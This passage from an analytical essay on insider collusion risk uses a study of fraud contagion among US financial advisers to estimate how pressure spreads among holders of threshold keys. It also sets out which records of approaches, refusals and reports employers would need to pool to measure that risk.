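US financial advisers are a rare group for whom researchers have both employment histories and misconduct records. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) gives the example of Stratton Oakmont, an investment firm expelled from the industry for fraud. Many of its advisers moved to other firms, where their new co-workers soon began committing similar frauds.

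That pattern could also arise if dishonest advisers seek out firms with dishonest staff. To separate the two explanations, the researchers used mergers, which gave some employees, but not others, new co-workers with a history of misconduct, according to *Gatton Prof Finds Financial Fraud Can Be Contagious*, from the Gatton College of Business and Economics. The published version of *Is Fraud Contagious?* compares branches of the same merging firm, so differences between firms cannot explain the result. Advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct after meeting such co-workers, and each case led to another 0.59 cases on average, according to the careers website Fairygodboss.

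This is good evidence that colleagues influence each other, but the effect is far weaker than the shared pressure in the key-holder example. If each compromised holder raised the others' probability by 37%, the three-of-five figure would rise to about 2 or 3 in 100,000, not 50. The offences also differ, because the study counted customer complaints that ended in a lost arbitration or a settlement of at least $10,000. Two advisers can each cheat their own customers without cooperating, whereas compromised guardians have to serve the same attacker to defeat a threshold. The adviser data also cannot measure the effect of an intelligence service targeting a whole team, which may be much stronger than that of a dishonest colleague.

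### What employers would have to record

Estimating the risk to a group would require employers to record four things:

- the size of every group of guardians, including groups with no incidents
- who was approached or threatened, and whether the same party approached the others
- who refused
- who reported the approach, and how quickly

Group size matters even when the number of offenders is known. Suppose the joint cases have an average of 2.25 compromised members. In Atwood's model, each person under pressure would then have about a 20% chance of giving way if the groups have five members, but only about a 4% chance if they have 20.

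Without a record of refusals, the analyst sees only the attempts that did damage. If five people each have a 20% chance of giving way, nobody does in about a third of attempts and only one person does in another 41%. An analyst who looked only at attempts that compromised two or more people would find that 45% of those under pressure had given way. Atwood warns about this bias and corrects for it mathematically, but the correction relies on the model being right. Unlike control rods, guardians can supply the missing attempts directly by reporting the bribes they refuse.

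Refusals also show whether pressure is rare and powerful or frequent and weak. A 1-in-1,000 chance of pressure that half the holders give in to adds 5 compromises per 10,000 holders, as does a 5-in-1,000 chance of pressure that a tenth give in to. But the chance of losing at least three of five holders is about 5 in 10,000 in the first case and 0.5 in 10,000 in the second.

Reports matter because a recruiter who needs three people has to approach at least three, any of whom could report it. Suppose each of the five holders has a 50% chance of giving in, half of those who refuse report it, and the first report ends the operation. A recruiter who approaches them one at a time then succeeds about 27% of the time, compared with 50% if nobody reports.

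No single employer has enough groups to measure such rare events. Even if every attempt were discovered, about 3,000 groups would need to serve a full term without shared pressure to show, by the rule of three, that such pressure affects fewer than 1 group in 1,000 over that term. Employers would have to pool their records, including those from groups that nobody approached.
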